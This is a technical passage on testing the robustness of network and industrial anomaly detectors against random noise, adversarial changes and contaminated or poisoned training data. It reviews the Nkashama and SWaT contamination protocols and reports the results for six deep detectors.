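A linear classifier shows how much the effects of random and adversarial changes to an input can differ. It computes w·x + b and flags the input x if the result is positive. Let the weight vector w have length 1, so that the result is the signed distance from x to the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs. Suppose x has 10,000 coordinates and is on the flagged side, at distance 1 from the boundary.

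An opponent who knows w can move x straight towards the boundary and reach it with a change of length 1. If all 10,000 weights are the same size, each is 0.01 in absolute value, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. The opponent then needs to change each coordinate by only 0.01.

Now suppose that each coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.33. The squared length of the noise averages 10,000 × 0.33² = 1,089, so its length is about 33, which is 33 times that of the opponent's change. But only the part of the noise that lies along w affects the classifier's answer. Because w has length 1, that part is also Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.33, however many coordinates there are. To flip the answer, it must fall below −1, which is 3.03 standard deviations below zero, and the probability of that is only about 0.12%.

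*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) derives the same kind of result for two dimensions. The prediction stays the same with probability Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance to the decision boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The gap between random noise and an opponent's change depends on the number of coordinates, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of that number. Images have thousands of coordinates, but a flow in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset has only 83 features. The same noise added to a flow would have a length of about 3, which is three times the length of the opponent's change instead of 33 times. Results from images may therefore exaggerate the gap for network data.

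With a linear classifier and the same noise everywhere, the two measures still rank inputs in the same order, because both depend only on d. This no longer holds when the boundary bends. Scher and Trügler also analyse a rule that gives a positive answer only if two features both exceed their limits. If an input is two standard deviations above one limit and far above the other, noise flips the answer 2.3% of the time. If it is two standard deviations above both, an adversary needs the same size of change to flip the answer, but noise flips it 4.5% of the time because it can push either feature below its limit.

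### Does one kind of robustness predict the other?

Scher and Trügler looked for this mismatch in trained models. For each test input, they measured the distance to the nearest input that the model classified differently, which is the adversarial measure, and the share of 10,000 random changes that did not alter the classification. They tested a random forest on a two-class version of the Iris flower data and a neural network on the Ionosphere data, which has 32 features of radar signals. On both datasets, the two measures' rankings of the inputs only partly agreed, and the strength of the correlation depended on how much noise they assumed.

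Their third test used realistic noise. A neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport would be below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative estimates for each hour, which gave the uncertainty of each input. For many hours the prediction almost never changed, and no hour had more than a 50% chance of a change. A forecaster could not have learned this from the adversarial distances. However, the sampling method counts a stable wrong answer as robust, and it becomes impractical with many features.

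Later studies compare whole models and often use adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to be as damaging as possible. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven image datasets. The table shows three of them, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same small colour photographs. The last two columns give the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under random noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel.

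| Training | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy under a strong attack | Answers kept, noise up to 0.03 | Answers kept, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Training with noise made the model much better at handling noise but did not help against the attack. Adversarial training helped with both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also makes a model robust to random changes, but that training for robustness to random changes does not generally make it robust to adversarial ones.

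The adversarially trained model got more unchanged images wrong than the model trained with noise, but the last two columns don't show this because they leave out images that each model got wrong from the start. Multiplying these columns by each model's accuracy on unchanged images gives the approximate share of all images it gets right under noise. At 0.03, this is 93% for the model trained with noise and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, it is 66% and 80%. Someone who expects only mild noise would do better with the model trained with noise, which also took a tenth of the time to train.

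The finding that resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to attack seems solid. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that in earlier work, training on random changes left worst-case robustness near zero. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) found a similar gap without noise training. Two of its medical image classifiers kept 92% and 96% of their original performance under common corruptions, but only 18% and 30% under the stronger of two attacks. The one that kept more also started from a lower score on most datasets, so its higher percentages don't necessarily make it the better model.

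It is less clear whether adversarial training helps with natural changes larger than noise. The most encouraging results come from *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on five sets of medical images and tested them on versions with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the corrupted images in four of the five sets. On corrupted retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%, while accuracy on clean scans fell from 82.9% to 72.6%. Mouton and colleagues point out that they used only artificial corruptions and didn't compare adversarial training with training on corrupted images.

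*From Snow to Rain* (2026) compared ordinary adversarial training with methods that trained on a model of the expected weather, using traffic signs in simulated snow and rain. The weather-based methods consistently did better and kept 75% accuracy under severe corruption. If a tester knows what change to expect, it therefore seems better to prepare for that change than to rely on adversarial training.

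*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 existing image models. Adversarially trained models did better than their normally trained counterparts under attack and on images in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches, but were less accurate on ordinary images. Larger training sets made models more robust to corruptions but made transformers, one of the main types of network, less robust to attack. A change that improves one kind of robustness can therefore reduce the other.

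Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers trained on labelled examples of every class. Anomaly detectors are not trained this way, and their inputs usually have far fewer features. None of these studies shows how much an anomaly detector's adversarial robustness carries over to unexpected data, or the reverse, so a tester should measure each separately.

### The case against separating them

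One objection to this distinction is that adversarial examples are simply the worst case of distribution shift. On this view, models fail in both situations because they rely on superficial patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data. Noise, fog and attackers all disrupt those patterns, but attackers do so most efficiently. Separating the two would then encourage researchers to work on tiny pixel changes and neglect the changes that models encounter in use.

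An opponent who replaces every input x with the allowed x′ that gives the highest loss creates a new distribution of inputs. The worst-case error is the expected loss over that distribution. It is also the highest expected loss over any distribution produced by moving each input within its allowed set.

Mouton and colleagues provide evidence that weakness to adversarial attacks and weakness to ordinary corruption have a common cause. They took training images that a network classified correctly, altered each one very slightly until the network gave a randomly chosen label, and stored it under that label. The images would look unchanged but mislabelled to a radiologist, because only patterns too faint to notice matched the new labels. A second network trained on these images scored 59% on the original test images of one tissue dataset, where guessing would give 11%, so the faint patterns are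 useful for prediction. But on corrupted images, networks trained this way did only slightly better than chance in four of the five datasets, because corruption destroyed the same patterns that an opponent exploits.

The two problems may need different remedies even though they share a cause. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts from a finding by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) that adversarial training can make a model rely more on misleading features. For instance, in a well-known set of bird photographs, most water birds appear in front of water, so a model may learn to recognise the background and then do badly on a water bird photographed on land.

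Wang and colleagues studied when this happens, using a linear classifier with two features. One feature always matched the label, while the other, misleading feature matched it only in a certain share of the training data. The test data broke the link between the misleading feature and the label. If that link was strong in training and the misleading feature was easier to learn, training on adversarially altered data made the test results worse. If the link was only moderate, or the reliable feature was easier to learn, altering every coordinate of the training data by a small fixed amount could improve the results. They confirmed these findings only on artificial data, since it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real data, but the findings could explain why studies of real images disagree.

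Researchers who study small perturbations can accept that these are a tiny part of what models need to withstand and still study them to find out whether a model relies on patterns that no person would use. This is a good reason for the research, but it doesn't help someone predict how well a detector will work with a new router.

Adversarial examples may well be a kind of distribution shift, but they need a different test because the opponent's distribution depends on the model. A new router changes the traffic in the same way whichever detector the company has installed, so the company can record that traffic once and test every candidate detector on it. An opponent would respond to a new detector by sending different traffic. A fixed test set of adversarial inputs made to fool the old detector may therefore not fool the new one, giving it an undeserved good score.

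### Contamination and poisoning

The distinction also applies to training data. The same attack record can enter a training set because nobody noticed it (contamination) or because an opponent put it there (poisoning). Its effect on training is the same in both cases, and only the rule for selecting it differs.

Let S be the clean training set, C a set of k attack records that enter it, and R the error of the resulting detector on a fixed test set. Then the quantities are:

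contamination: the average of R(train(S + C)) when C is drawn by chance

poisoning: the maximum of R(train(S + C)) over every C that the opponent could insert

Suppose a very simple detector flags any connection whose duration differs from the training average by more than 5 seconds. Its training set has 99 normal connections that average 4 seconds, plus one attack. The attack comes from a pool of 100 attacks, of which 99 last 10 seconds and one lasts 1,000 seconds.

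If a tester picks the attack at random, the training average will almost always be 4.06 seconds. A new 10-second attack differs from this by 5.94 seconds, so the detector flags it. An opponent would insert the 1,000-second attack and raise the average to 13.96 seconds. The detector would then miss 10-second attacks, which differ from the average by only 3.96 seconds, and flag ordinary 4-second connections. A random pick would select the 1,000-second attack only one time in a hundred, so a tester who repeated the experiment with ten random picks would have about a 10% chance of seeing the problem.

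An attacker who chooses the same number of records from the same pool can always do at least as much damage as random selection does on average. A detector that fails a contamination test would therefore also fail against such an attacker, but passing the test gives no assurance that it would withstand poisoning.

Training data is poisoned when an opponent alters it on purpose, while malicious records that end up in it for other reasons are contamination. The bots in UGR'16 belonged to criminals, but as far as anyone knows, nobody chose their traffic to spoil a detector later trained on it, so for testing purposes it counts as contamination. An opponent who deliberately inserts attack records is poisoning the data, even without knowing which records do the most harm. A contamination test would still predict the damage fairly well if the opponent's records resemble those in the test.

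### Unsettled terminology

Many papers don't make these distinctions, and some make them differently. In 2022, Nkashama and colleagues used "data poisoning" and "data contamination" interchangeably, describing both as a technique for fooling models. They also listed adversarial attacks alongside contamination as practical threats to anomaly detectors. But their experiments added attack records from a held-out pool without searching for the most damaging ones. The results therefore support conclusions about contamination, but give only a minimum for the damage an adversary could do.

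By 2024, Nkashama and colleagues had come closer to drawing the distinction. They defined contamination as the "inadvertent inclusion" of attack-related data in training sets presumed benign, and specified that their experiments did not alter the features of the added records. But their list of causes still includes deliberate injection by adversaries, alongside misconfigured equipment and attacks that go unnoticed during recording.

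Surveys of the wider field usually treat adversarial robustness as one branch of robustness. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers and found the notion of robustness "ill-defined". The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's parameters, but the two branches they identify, adversarial and natural, both concern changes to its inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh make the same division and also count visible changes, such as sunglasses worn to defeat face recognition, as adversarial. Contamination of the training set has no clear place in either survey's division.

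Other researchers treat adversarial robustness as if it were all of robustness. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) first defines robustness broadly, as stable performance under a variety of conditions. He then says that researchers commonly test it adversarially because people want stability even in unforeseen situations, and he gives only the worst-case formula. This reasoning works if the unforeseen situation is in the set of allowed changes. A set limited to small changes to known inputs won't include a new protocol or a different network.

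"Robustness" can refer to the average case or the worst case, and readers can tell which from how the researchers chose the changed data. The result concerns the average case if they drew the data at random or recorded them under new conditions, and the worst case if they searched for data that made the tested model fail.

### Which kind of claim a tester needs

Someone planning a test can settle the matter with a few questions about where the detector will work.

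- Would anyone gain from a failure, and can they influence the data? Attackers gain whenever an intrusion detector misses them, and they control their own traffic, so a claim that it will keep catching determined attackers has to be adversarial. A detector that looks for worn bearings in a factory may have no opponent at all.
- Can they influence the training data as well? An operator who records live traffic from customers can't easily rule this out, because outsiders can send traffic to those customers. If the recordings come from a closed laboratory network, a contamination claim may be enough.
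- Would the data change if the company replaced the detector? If so, someone is adapting to it, and a fixed test set will overstate its robustness.
- How many attempts can an opponent make? In the linear example, noise flips the answer only 0.12% of the time. But an opponent who can try 1,000 random changes, and needs only one to work, will succeed with a probability of about 70%. A low average error is little comfort if failed attempts cost nothing.
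- What could the opponent actually change? Image researchers keep changes small so that a person would still see the same picture. An attacker on a network only needs the attack to keep working, and might add long delays or thousands of harmless packets. The allowed set should then contain every version of the attack that still works, however far it lies from the original.

If the tester can't describe that set, an adversarial claim has no domain, so no test can support it. The tester can still make an average-case claim, as the operator did, provided they state that it doesn't cover opponents.

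## Building a contaminated training set

To test the operator's claim, testers have to train the autoencoder on traffic that contains a known share of bots. They usually start with data whose labels they trust and add attacks to the normal records. They have to decide how many attacks to add, which ones, and what to keep fixed. A poor choice can lower the scores for reasons unrelated to contamination, or hide damage that contamination does cause.

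### Huber's model and the breakdown point

Statisticians often describe contaminated data with a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Every record comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of normal data, Q is the distribution of the contamination and ε is the contamination rate. If ε = 0.05, each record has a 95% chance of coming from P and a 5% chance of coming from Q. The model allows Q to be anything, because an analyst usually doesn't know what has got into the data. An experiment needs a specific Q, such as the attack records in a public dataset, and its result might not hold for a different one.

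The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad records that can move it arbitrarily far. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses a definition that David Donoho and Huber published in 1983. Take a sample X of good observations, add a set Y of arbitrary values, and let ε be Y's share of the combined sample. For an estimator T, the breakdown point is

ε*(X, T) = inf{ ε : sup over Y of |T(X ∪ Y) − T(X)| = ∞ }

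The "sup" is the damage from the worst possible values of Y, and the "inf" is the smallest share of contaminated data at which that damage has no limit. A single huge value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is close to 0% in a large sample. The median's is about 50%. As Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) explain in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, no estimator can do better, because the clean data have to be in the majority.

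A detector's recall can't move by more than 1, so this definition doesn't apply to it directly. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) discusses a version that does apply, the smallest ε at which the contamination can move the estimate by at least δ. This δ corresponds to the tolerance in a robustness claim. In the operator's invented results, recall fell by 0.03 at 1% contamination and by 0.08 at 2%, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the detector broke down between those rates. The true breakdown point could be lower, since it depends on the worst possible contamination and the operator tried only one kind.

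### A limit that moves with the data

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. A simple detector flags any reading above the mean plus three standard deviations, which is 16. If 12% of the training records are anomalies with a reading of 110, the mean rises to 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 110 = 22. The variance becomes 0.88 × 4 + 0.88 × 0.12 × 100², or about 1,060, so the standard deviation is about 32.6. The limit rises to about 120, so the detector no longer flags readings of 110.

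Another detector could replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. With 12% contamination, the median is about 10.3 and the MAD is about 2.4, which gives a limit of 17.4.

| Share of training readings at 110 | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 MAD |
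|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 5% | 80.6 | 16.5 |
| 8% | 99.6 | 16.9 |
| 12% | 119.7 | 17.4 |

At 5% and 8%, the first detector still flags readings of 110 but would miss a new anomaly with a reading of 50, so a tester who tried only readings of 110 would find nothing wrong.

Rousseeuw and Hubert call this the masking effect, and show it with five measurements of a length, one of which has its decimal point in the wrong place (63.1 instead of 6.31). The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below their cutoff of 2.5. No value in a sample of five can be more than 4/√5, or 1.79, standard deviations from the mean, so the rule can't flag anything in a sample of that size. When the median and MAD replace the mean and standard deviation, the wrong value scores 1,277.5. However, the median is less precise than the mean when the data are clean and normally distributed.

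### The Nkashama protocol

We can calculate how contamination moves these two limits, but no formula does this for a deep network. Testers instead train the network at several contamination rates and measure the effect. In 2022, Nkashama and colleagues published a protocol for doing this with intrusion detectors.

They first draw a random half of the normal records for training and keep the other half for testing, because testing on training records would make the scores too high.

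They then put 20% or 40% of the attack records in a separate contamination set, and the rest in the test set. Attacks enter the training data only from the contamination set. Without this separation, the same attack record could appear in training as supposedly normal traffic and again in the test, which would then measure whether the detector remembers that record rather than whether it recognises that kind of attack. KDDCUP, an old benchmark of simulated traffic on a military network, contains duplicate records, so identical copies of an attack can still end up in both sets. NSL-KDD, a revised version, leaves out the duplicates.

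For each contamination rate (0%, 5%, 8% and 12%), they add attacks drawn at random from the contamination set to the normal training records. They keep all the normal records, so a drop in performance can't come from having fewer normal examples.

The test set keeps the same proportions of normal and attack records at every contamination rate, because F1 can change with those proportions even if the detector doesn't. The detector in the earlier table caught 80 of 100 attacks and raised 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.73. Suppose a tester moves 50 of the 100 attacks from the test set to the training data, and the detector performs exactly as well as before. It now catches 40 of the remaining 50 attacks and still raises 40 false alarms, so precision falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and F1 falls to 0.62.

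Small datasets make this hard to avoid. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) add 457 anomalous images to the training data for VisA, a collection of product photographs, which leaves 743 for testing. They repeat this three times with different images. Each comparison between methods is fair because both methods are tested on the same images, but those images change between repetitions.

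Next, Nkashama and colleagues choose the threshold on a random fifth of the test set and score the detector on the rest, again to avoid leakage.

Finally, they repeat the procedure 20 times with new random splits and report the mean and standard deviation. This guards against mistaking a lucky split or lucky starting parameters for an effect of contamination. On KDDCUP at 5% contamination, one detector's F1 had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a single run would have been very unreliable. With 20 runs, the standard error of the mean is 21/√20, or about 4.7 points. All the runs use the same dataset, so this error doesn't include variation between computer networks.

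### How many records to add

To reach a final contamination rate α, a tester who has n normal records must add m attacks so that m/(n + m) = α. Solving for m gives

m = αn / (1 − α)

With 1,000 normal records and a target of 12%, m is 137 after rounding up. Adding 120 records, which is 12% of 1,000, would give a rate of only 10.7%.

The contamination set has to be large enough to supply these records. The reduced version of KDDCUP that Nkashama and colleagues used has 494,021 records, of which they count 19.69% as attacks. If half of the normal records, about 198,400, go into training, a 12% contamination rate requires about 27,050 attacks. A contamination set with 20% of the attacks has only about 19,500, enough for a rate of 8.9%. One with 40% has about 38,900, which is enough. The table shows the same calculation, under the same assumption, for all the datasets in the 2022 and 2024 papers.

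| Dataset | Normal training records | Attacks needed for 12% | 20% of attacks | 40% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 198,400 | 27,050 | 19,500 | 38,900 |
| NSL-KDD | 38,500 | 5,300 | 14,300 | 28,600 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 6,742,000 | 919,000 | 550,000 | 1,099,000 |
| Kitsune | 9,912,000 | 1,352,000 | 1,187,000 | 2,374,000 |
| CIC-IoT23 | 1,704,000 | 232,000 | 253,000 | 505,000 |

The smaller contamination set is enough for only two of the five datasets. It can supply a 12% contamination rate only if attacks make up at least 25% of the dataset. For the other three, a tester must use the larger set or draw some attacks more than once.

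The tester should also use the same contamination set at every rate. On KDDCUP, setting aside 20% of the attacks leaves a test set with about 28% attacks, while setting aside 40% leaves one with about 23%. Using the larger contamination set only for the 12% rate would therefore change the test set at the highest contamination rate.

*Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) uses the same formula for rates of up to 20% and reserves half of the anomalies for contamination. This is feasible only on datasets with many anomalies, so the experiment uses eight whose anomaly rate is at least 30%. One of them, SpamBase, has only four normal records left in its test set, so its false-positive rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Its results are the noisiest of the eight.

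This experiment also nests its contaminated sets. The 5% set contains every anomaly from the 2% set plus some more, and so on. The difference in results between two contamination rates then reflects only the added anomalies, whereas drawing a fresh sample at each rate also changes which anomalies are present. Nesting seems the better choice, as long as the tester repeats the experiment with several different draws.

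### Errors in the printed procedure

In 2024, Nkashama and colleagues published a more detailed version with pseudo-code, but the pseudo-code and the text differ on how to split the attacks. In the text, a share γ₊ of the attacks (20% or 40%) goes into the contamination set and the rest into the test set. The pseudo-code reverses these shares, putting γ₊ in the test set and 1 − γ₊ in the contamination set.

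With γ₊ = 20% on KDDCUP, following the text gives a test set with about 77,800 attacks, while following the pseudo-code gives one with about 19,500. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of normal records would have an F1 of 0.92 on the first test set and 0.86 on the second. Anyone comparing a new detector with the published results therefore needs to check the program that produced them.

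The pseudo-code passes the trained model back into training at the next contamination rate. If someone copied this literally and the parameters carried over, the detector at 12% contamination would also have trained on the cleaner sets, which could hide some of the damage. The detector should start again from random parameters at each rate.

The pseudo-code also prepares the features before the loop that adds attacks. This includes min-max scaling, which maps each feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1. In the sensor example, most normal readings lie between 4 and 16. If a reading of 110 sets the maximum, that range shrinks to about a ninth of the scale, and normal readings become harder to distinguish. Scaling once keeps the features comparable across contamination rates, but it leaves out this effect. An operator who doesn't know about the contamination would scale the contaminated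 data.

### The water-treatment protocol

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT, sensor recordings from a water-treatment testbed, some made during staged attacks. Their data contain 395,298 normal records and 54,621 attack records, each with 44 measurements. For all but one detector, they split the records at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The detectors train only on the normal records in the training part, and the attack records in that part form the contamination set.

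They contaminate the training data in three ways, with budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%:

- Random injection adds attack records drawn at random. This imitates missing labels, or a careless merging of files.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attacks closest to the average normal record, which a person checking the data might be more likely to overlook.
- Feature noise adds no attacks. It slightly alters some of the normal records, to imitate corrupted storage or faulty processing.

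With the full training pool, a 10% budget means adding about 27,700 of the 38,200 available attacks, or 72%, so the targeted and random methods must select many of the same records. At a 1% budget, each method selects only 7% of the attacks, so comparing them is more informative.

The average can also be a poor guide to what looks normal. If a tank is usually either nearly empty or nearly full, its average level is half full, which may rarely occur. An attack that leaves the tank half full would count as very similar to normal data, although a detector that compares it with its nearest neighbours would flag it as unusual. Ozbek and colleagues recognise this problem and don't present the method as a worst case.

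The feature noise is very mild. The noise added to each measurement has a standard deviation 0.15 times that of the measurement. Independent noise of this size increases the standard deviation of the altered records by about 1%, since √(1 + 0.15²) = 1.011. Over a training set in which 10% of the records are altered, the increase is about 0.1%. The noise could still disturb relationships between measurements, but its small effect on the detectors is unsurprising. Ozbek and colleagues limit their conclusion to this noise level.

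### Ten percent of what?

The 10% budget in the SWaT experiment is a share of the clean training set. With N normal records, the two injection methods add 0.1N attacks, so the final contamination rate is 0.1N / 1.1N, or 9.09%. Budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% give final rates of 0.99%, 2.91% and 4.76%. Feature noise changes existing records without adding any, so a 10% budget alters 10% of the final set.

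Such a small difference can change the outcome. In the sensor example, a final rate of 9.09% moves the mean-based limit to 105.5, so the detector still flags readings of 110. At exactly 10%, the limit is 110.2 and the detector misses them all. Chae and colleagues use both ways of counting in different experiments and name each one, which makes their rates easy to compare with other people's. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) describes contaminating a fraction of the normal training set, which could mean adding anomalies or replacing normal records with them.

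Replacing normal examples with anomalies, as in the operator's claim, makes the budget equal to the final rate but leaves fewer normal examples. This hardly matters with 80,000 flows, but replacing 20% of a factory's 200 normal images would leave only 160. Adding anomalies seems better for small datasets.

Testers also need to specify what a contamination rate counts, because the same training set can have several rates. Chae and colleagues study detectors that divide each image into patches and store some of the training patches as examples of normal. In one experiment, 5% of the training images were anomalous, but only about 0.4% of the patches showed a defect, because most of a scratched product looks normal. Defects made up 6.5% of the stored patches, because the detector selects patches to cover as much variety as possible and so stores a larger share of the rare ones.

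Time series have a similar problem. *COMET* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) contaminates 5% of the time steps in a recording, half of them with isolated anomalies. Each training example is a window of 100 steps. If the isolated anomalies fall at random, about 92% of windows (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) contain at least one, even though the stated contamination rate is 5%.

### Clean or contaminated threshold data

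In the sensor example, contamination harms only the threshold. The anomaly score is the reading itself, so anomalies at 110 still rank above nearly all normal readings and AUROC stays at almost exactly 1. A tester who set the threshold on clean data would put it at 16 and conclude that contamination does no damage.

Ozbek and colleagues choose a new threshold for each contaminated detector, always using the same correctly labelled validation data, so any change in the results must come from how the detector scores the records. They acknowledge that this approach may be too optimistic, since the mistake that contaminated the training data could also affect the validation data. The Nkashama protocol also uses correctly labelled attacks to set its threshold.

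Few operators could do the same. The SWaT validation set contains about 8,200 labelled attacks, and an operator with that many would probably use them to look for similar records in the training data. An operator without labels might set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of recent traffic. Suppose 2% of that traffic comes from bots, and the detector gives every bot flow a higher score than any harmless flow. The threshold would fall in the middle of the bots' scores, so the detector would miss half of them despite ranking the flows perfectly.

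It would be best to run the test twice, setting the threshold once on clean data and once on data contaminated at the same rate as the training set. The first run shows whether training on contaminated records has damaged the scores. The second shows what would happen to an operator who hadn't noticed the contamination. If a detector fails only the second run, the operator needs a better way to set the threshold and may not need a different detector.

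### Which anomalies to add

Real attacks are a natural choice for testing whether unnoticed attacks in the training data harm a detector. They have realistic features, and the test set can contain other attacks of the same kinds. But they must be labelled, and each one used for training leaves one fewer for testing.

Park and colleagues use synthetic anomalies instead. Some set a fifth of the variables to a value three standard deviations from the mean, and others add a gradual drift over 20 time steps. This lets them contaminate unlabeled recordings without changing the test set. But the synthetic anomalies may look nothing like the real ones in the test set. A detector that learns to accept brief spikes in a water plant's readings may still detect an attacker opening a valve. On SWaT, Park and colleagues' own detector scored higher with 25% contamination than with none. Synthetic anomalies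 probably model recording faults better than they model unnoticed attacks.

A training set built from real data can also be unrealistic. In the original KDDCUP, about 80% of the records are attacks, so in 2022 Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make the larger class normal. The "attacks" they added to the training data were therefore ordinary traffic, and the "normal" records were attacks. The results still show how a detector responds when a less common class contaminates a more common one, but they are weak evidence of how it responds to attacks hidden in ordinary traffic.

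The contamination can mix all types of attack or contain only one. If it is drawn from all the attacks in the dataset, the results are an average weighted towards the most common types. Few examples of rare types enter the training set, so the test gives little evidence of whether the detector would learn to ignore them. Real contamination may also come mostly from one source, like the botnet in UGR'16. Nkashama and colleagues mix the types in their main experiments, but add one type at a time in their tests with 1% contamination. A thorough test would include both mixed and single-type contamination, and would report recall for the added type separately from recall for the others.

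Testers should check the original training data for contamination before adding any more. If 1% of the supposedly normal records are unlabelled attacks, the "clean" detector has been trained on data with 1% contamination, and a nominal rate of 5% is really 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95%. If the first 1% does most of the damage, the detector would appear to withstand contamination well, because the baseline would already include that damage.

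### Random or time-ordered splits

A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of conditions and attacks, which makes it easier to attribute a change in performance to contamination. However, neighbouring records in a time series are often almost identical. A water tank's level, for example, changes little between readings, so a random split puts near-copies of the training records in the test set.

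This can make the detector look too good before contamination, because it has seen almost the same normal records in training. After contamination, it may look too bad, because the added attacks are near-copies of those in the test set. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training records would then give many test attacks a score close to zero. On SWaT, such detectors lost more than half their F1 at a 1% budget of random injection, but it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the split.

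A time-ordered split trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, as an operator would. But attacks and operating conditions may change over time, so the training and test data may differ even at 0% contamination. For recordings with separate attacks, a good compromise might be to assign each whole attack to either the contamination set or the test set, with the same attack types in both.

Ozbek and colleagues use a time-ordered split for only one detector, an autoencoder that reads sequences of 30 records. They train it on the first 70% of the normal records and test it on the last 15% and the second half of the attack file. However, they take the attack records they add to its training data from the random split they made for the other detectors, which covers the whole attack period. Some of these records therefore probably also appear in the test set, an overlap that a separate contamination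 set should prevent.

Even Ozbek and colleagues' uncontaminated training set could contain traces of the attacks. Park and colleagues list two SWaT recordings, one of about 495,000 time steps from normal operation before the attacks, and a test recording of 449,919 time steps, 12.14% of them anomalous. Ozbek and colleagues' whole dataset has exactly the same size and attack share as the test recording, which suggests that their normal records come from the periods between attacks, when the plant may still have been recovering from the previous attack. Training on the earlier recording would avoid this problem, although differences between the two periods could then raise the number of false alarms.

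## How detectors respond to contaminated training data

Contamination lowers the scores of most detectors, but by very different amounts. At 12% contamination, one deep detector lost more than half of its F1 score on a dataset where another lost about four percentage points.

### Six deep detectors on network traffic

Both figures come from the 2022 experiments, in which Nkashama and colleagues compared six detectors:

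- DAE is a deep autoencoder that scores a flow by its reconstruction error.
- DUAD also uses an autoencoder, but regularly clusters its training data and keeps only the records that look normal.
- DAGMM compresses each flow, fits a mixture of bell curves to the results and treats flows in improbable regions as anomalies.
- DSEBM trains a network to give each flow an "energy", low for common patterns and high for rare ones.
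- ALAD learns to generate realistic traffic and scores a flow by how badly it reproduces it.
- NeuTraLAD learns several ways to transform a flow and scores it by how poorly the transformed versions match the original.

The table shows the average F1 over 20 runs, in percent, after clean training and at 12% contamination.

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
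| DUAD | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
| ALAD | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

DAGMM had the largest loss, a drop of 53 points in F1 on KDDCUP. Its F1 varied a lot between runs, but the standard error at 12% contamination is only about 3 points, far too small to explain the drop. DSEBM lost 4.2 points on the same data because it raised more false alarms. Its precision fell from 94.1% to 86.7%, while its recall stayed at about 99%.

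That result alone doesn't justify choosing DSEBM, which lost 15 points on NSL-KDD. It lost only one point on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but its F1 there was no better than a detector could get by flagging every flow. DUAD lost 0.2 points on NSL-KDD but 24 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Nkashama's group suggests that some attacks in the newer dataset closely resemble normal traffic, so DUAD can't easily remove them from its training data.

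Much of the autoencoder's drop in performance came at the lowest contamination rate. On NSL-KDD, it lost 10 points between 0% and 5% contamination, and only 3 more between 5% and 12%. The main experiments included no rates between 0% and 5%, so they don't show how little contamination can do damage.

### One percent of a single attack

A smaller experiment by Nkashama and colleagues partly fills this gap. They trained the autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 1% contamination from a single type of attack. F1 fell from 63% to 57% with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, to 50% with ordinary denial-of-service (DoS) attacks and to 53% with bots. With bot contamination, the autoencoder detected no bot attacks. The pooled F1 doesn't show this, because it also fell to 53% with 5% contamination from a mixture of attack types.

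The training set has about 6.7 million normal flows, so even 1% contamination means about 68,000 bot flows, many of them probably nearly identical. A mixture of attack types with the same total would contain far fewer flows of each type.

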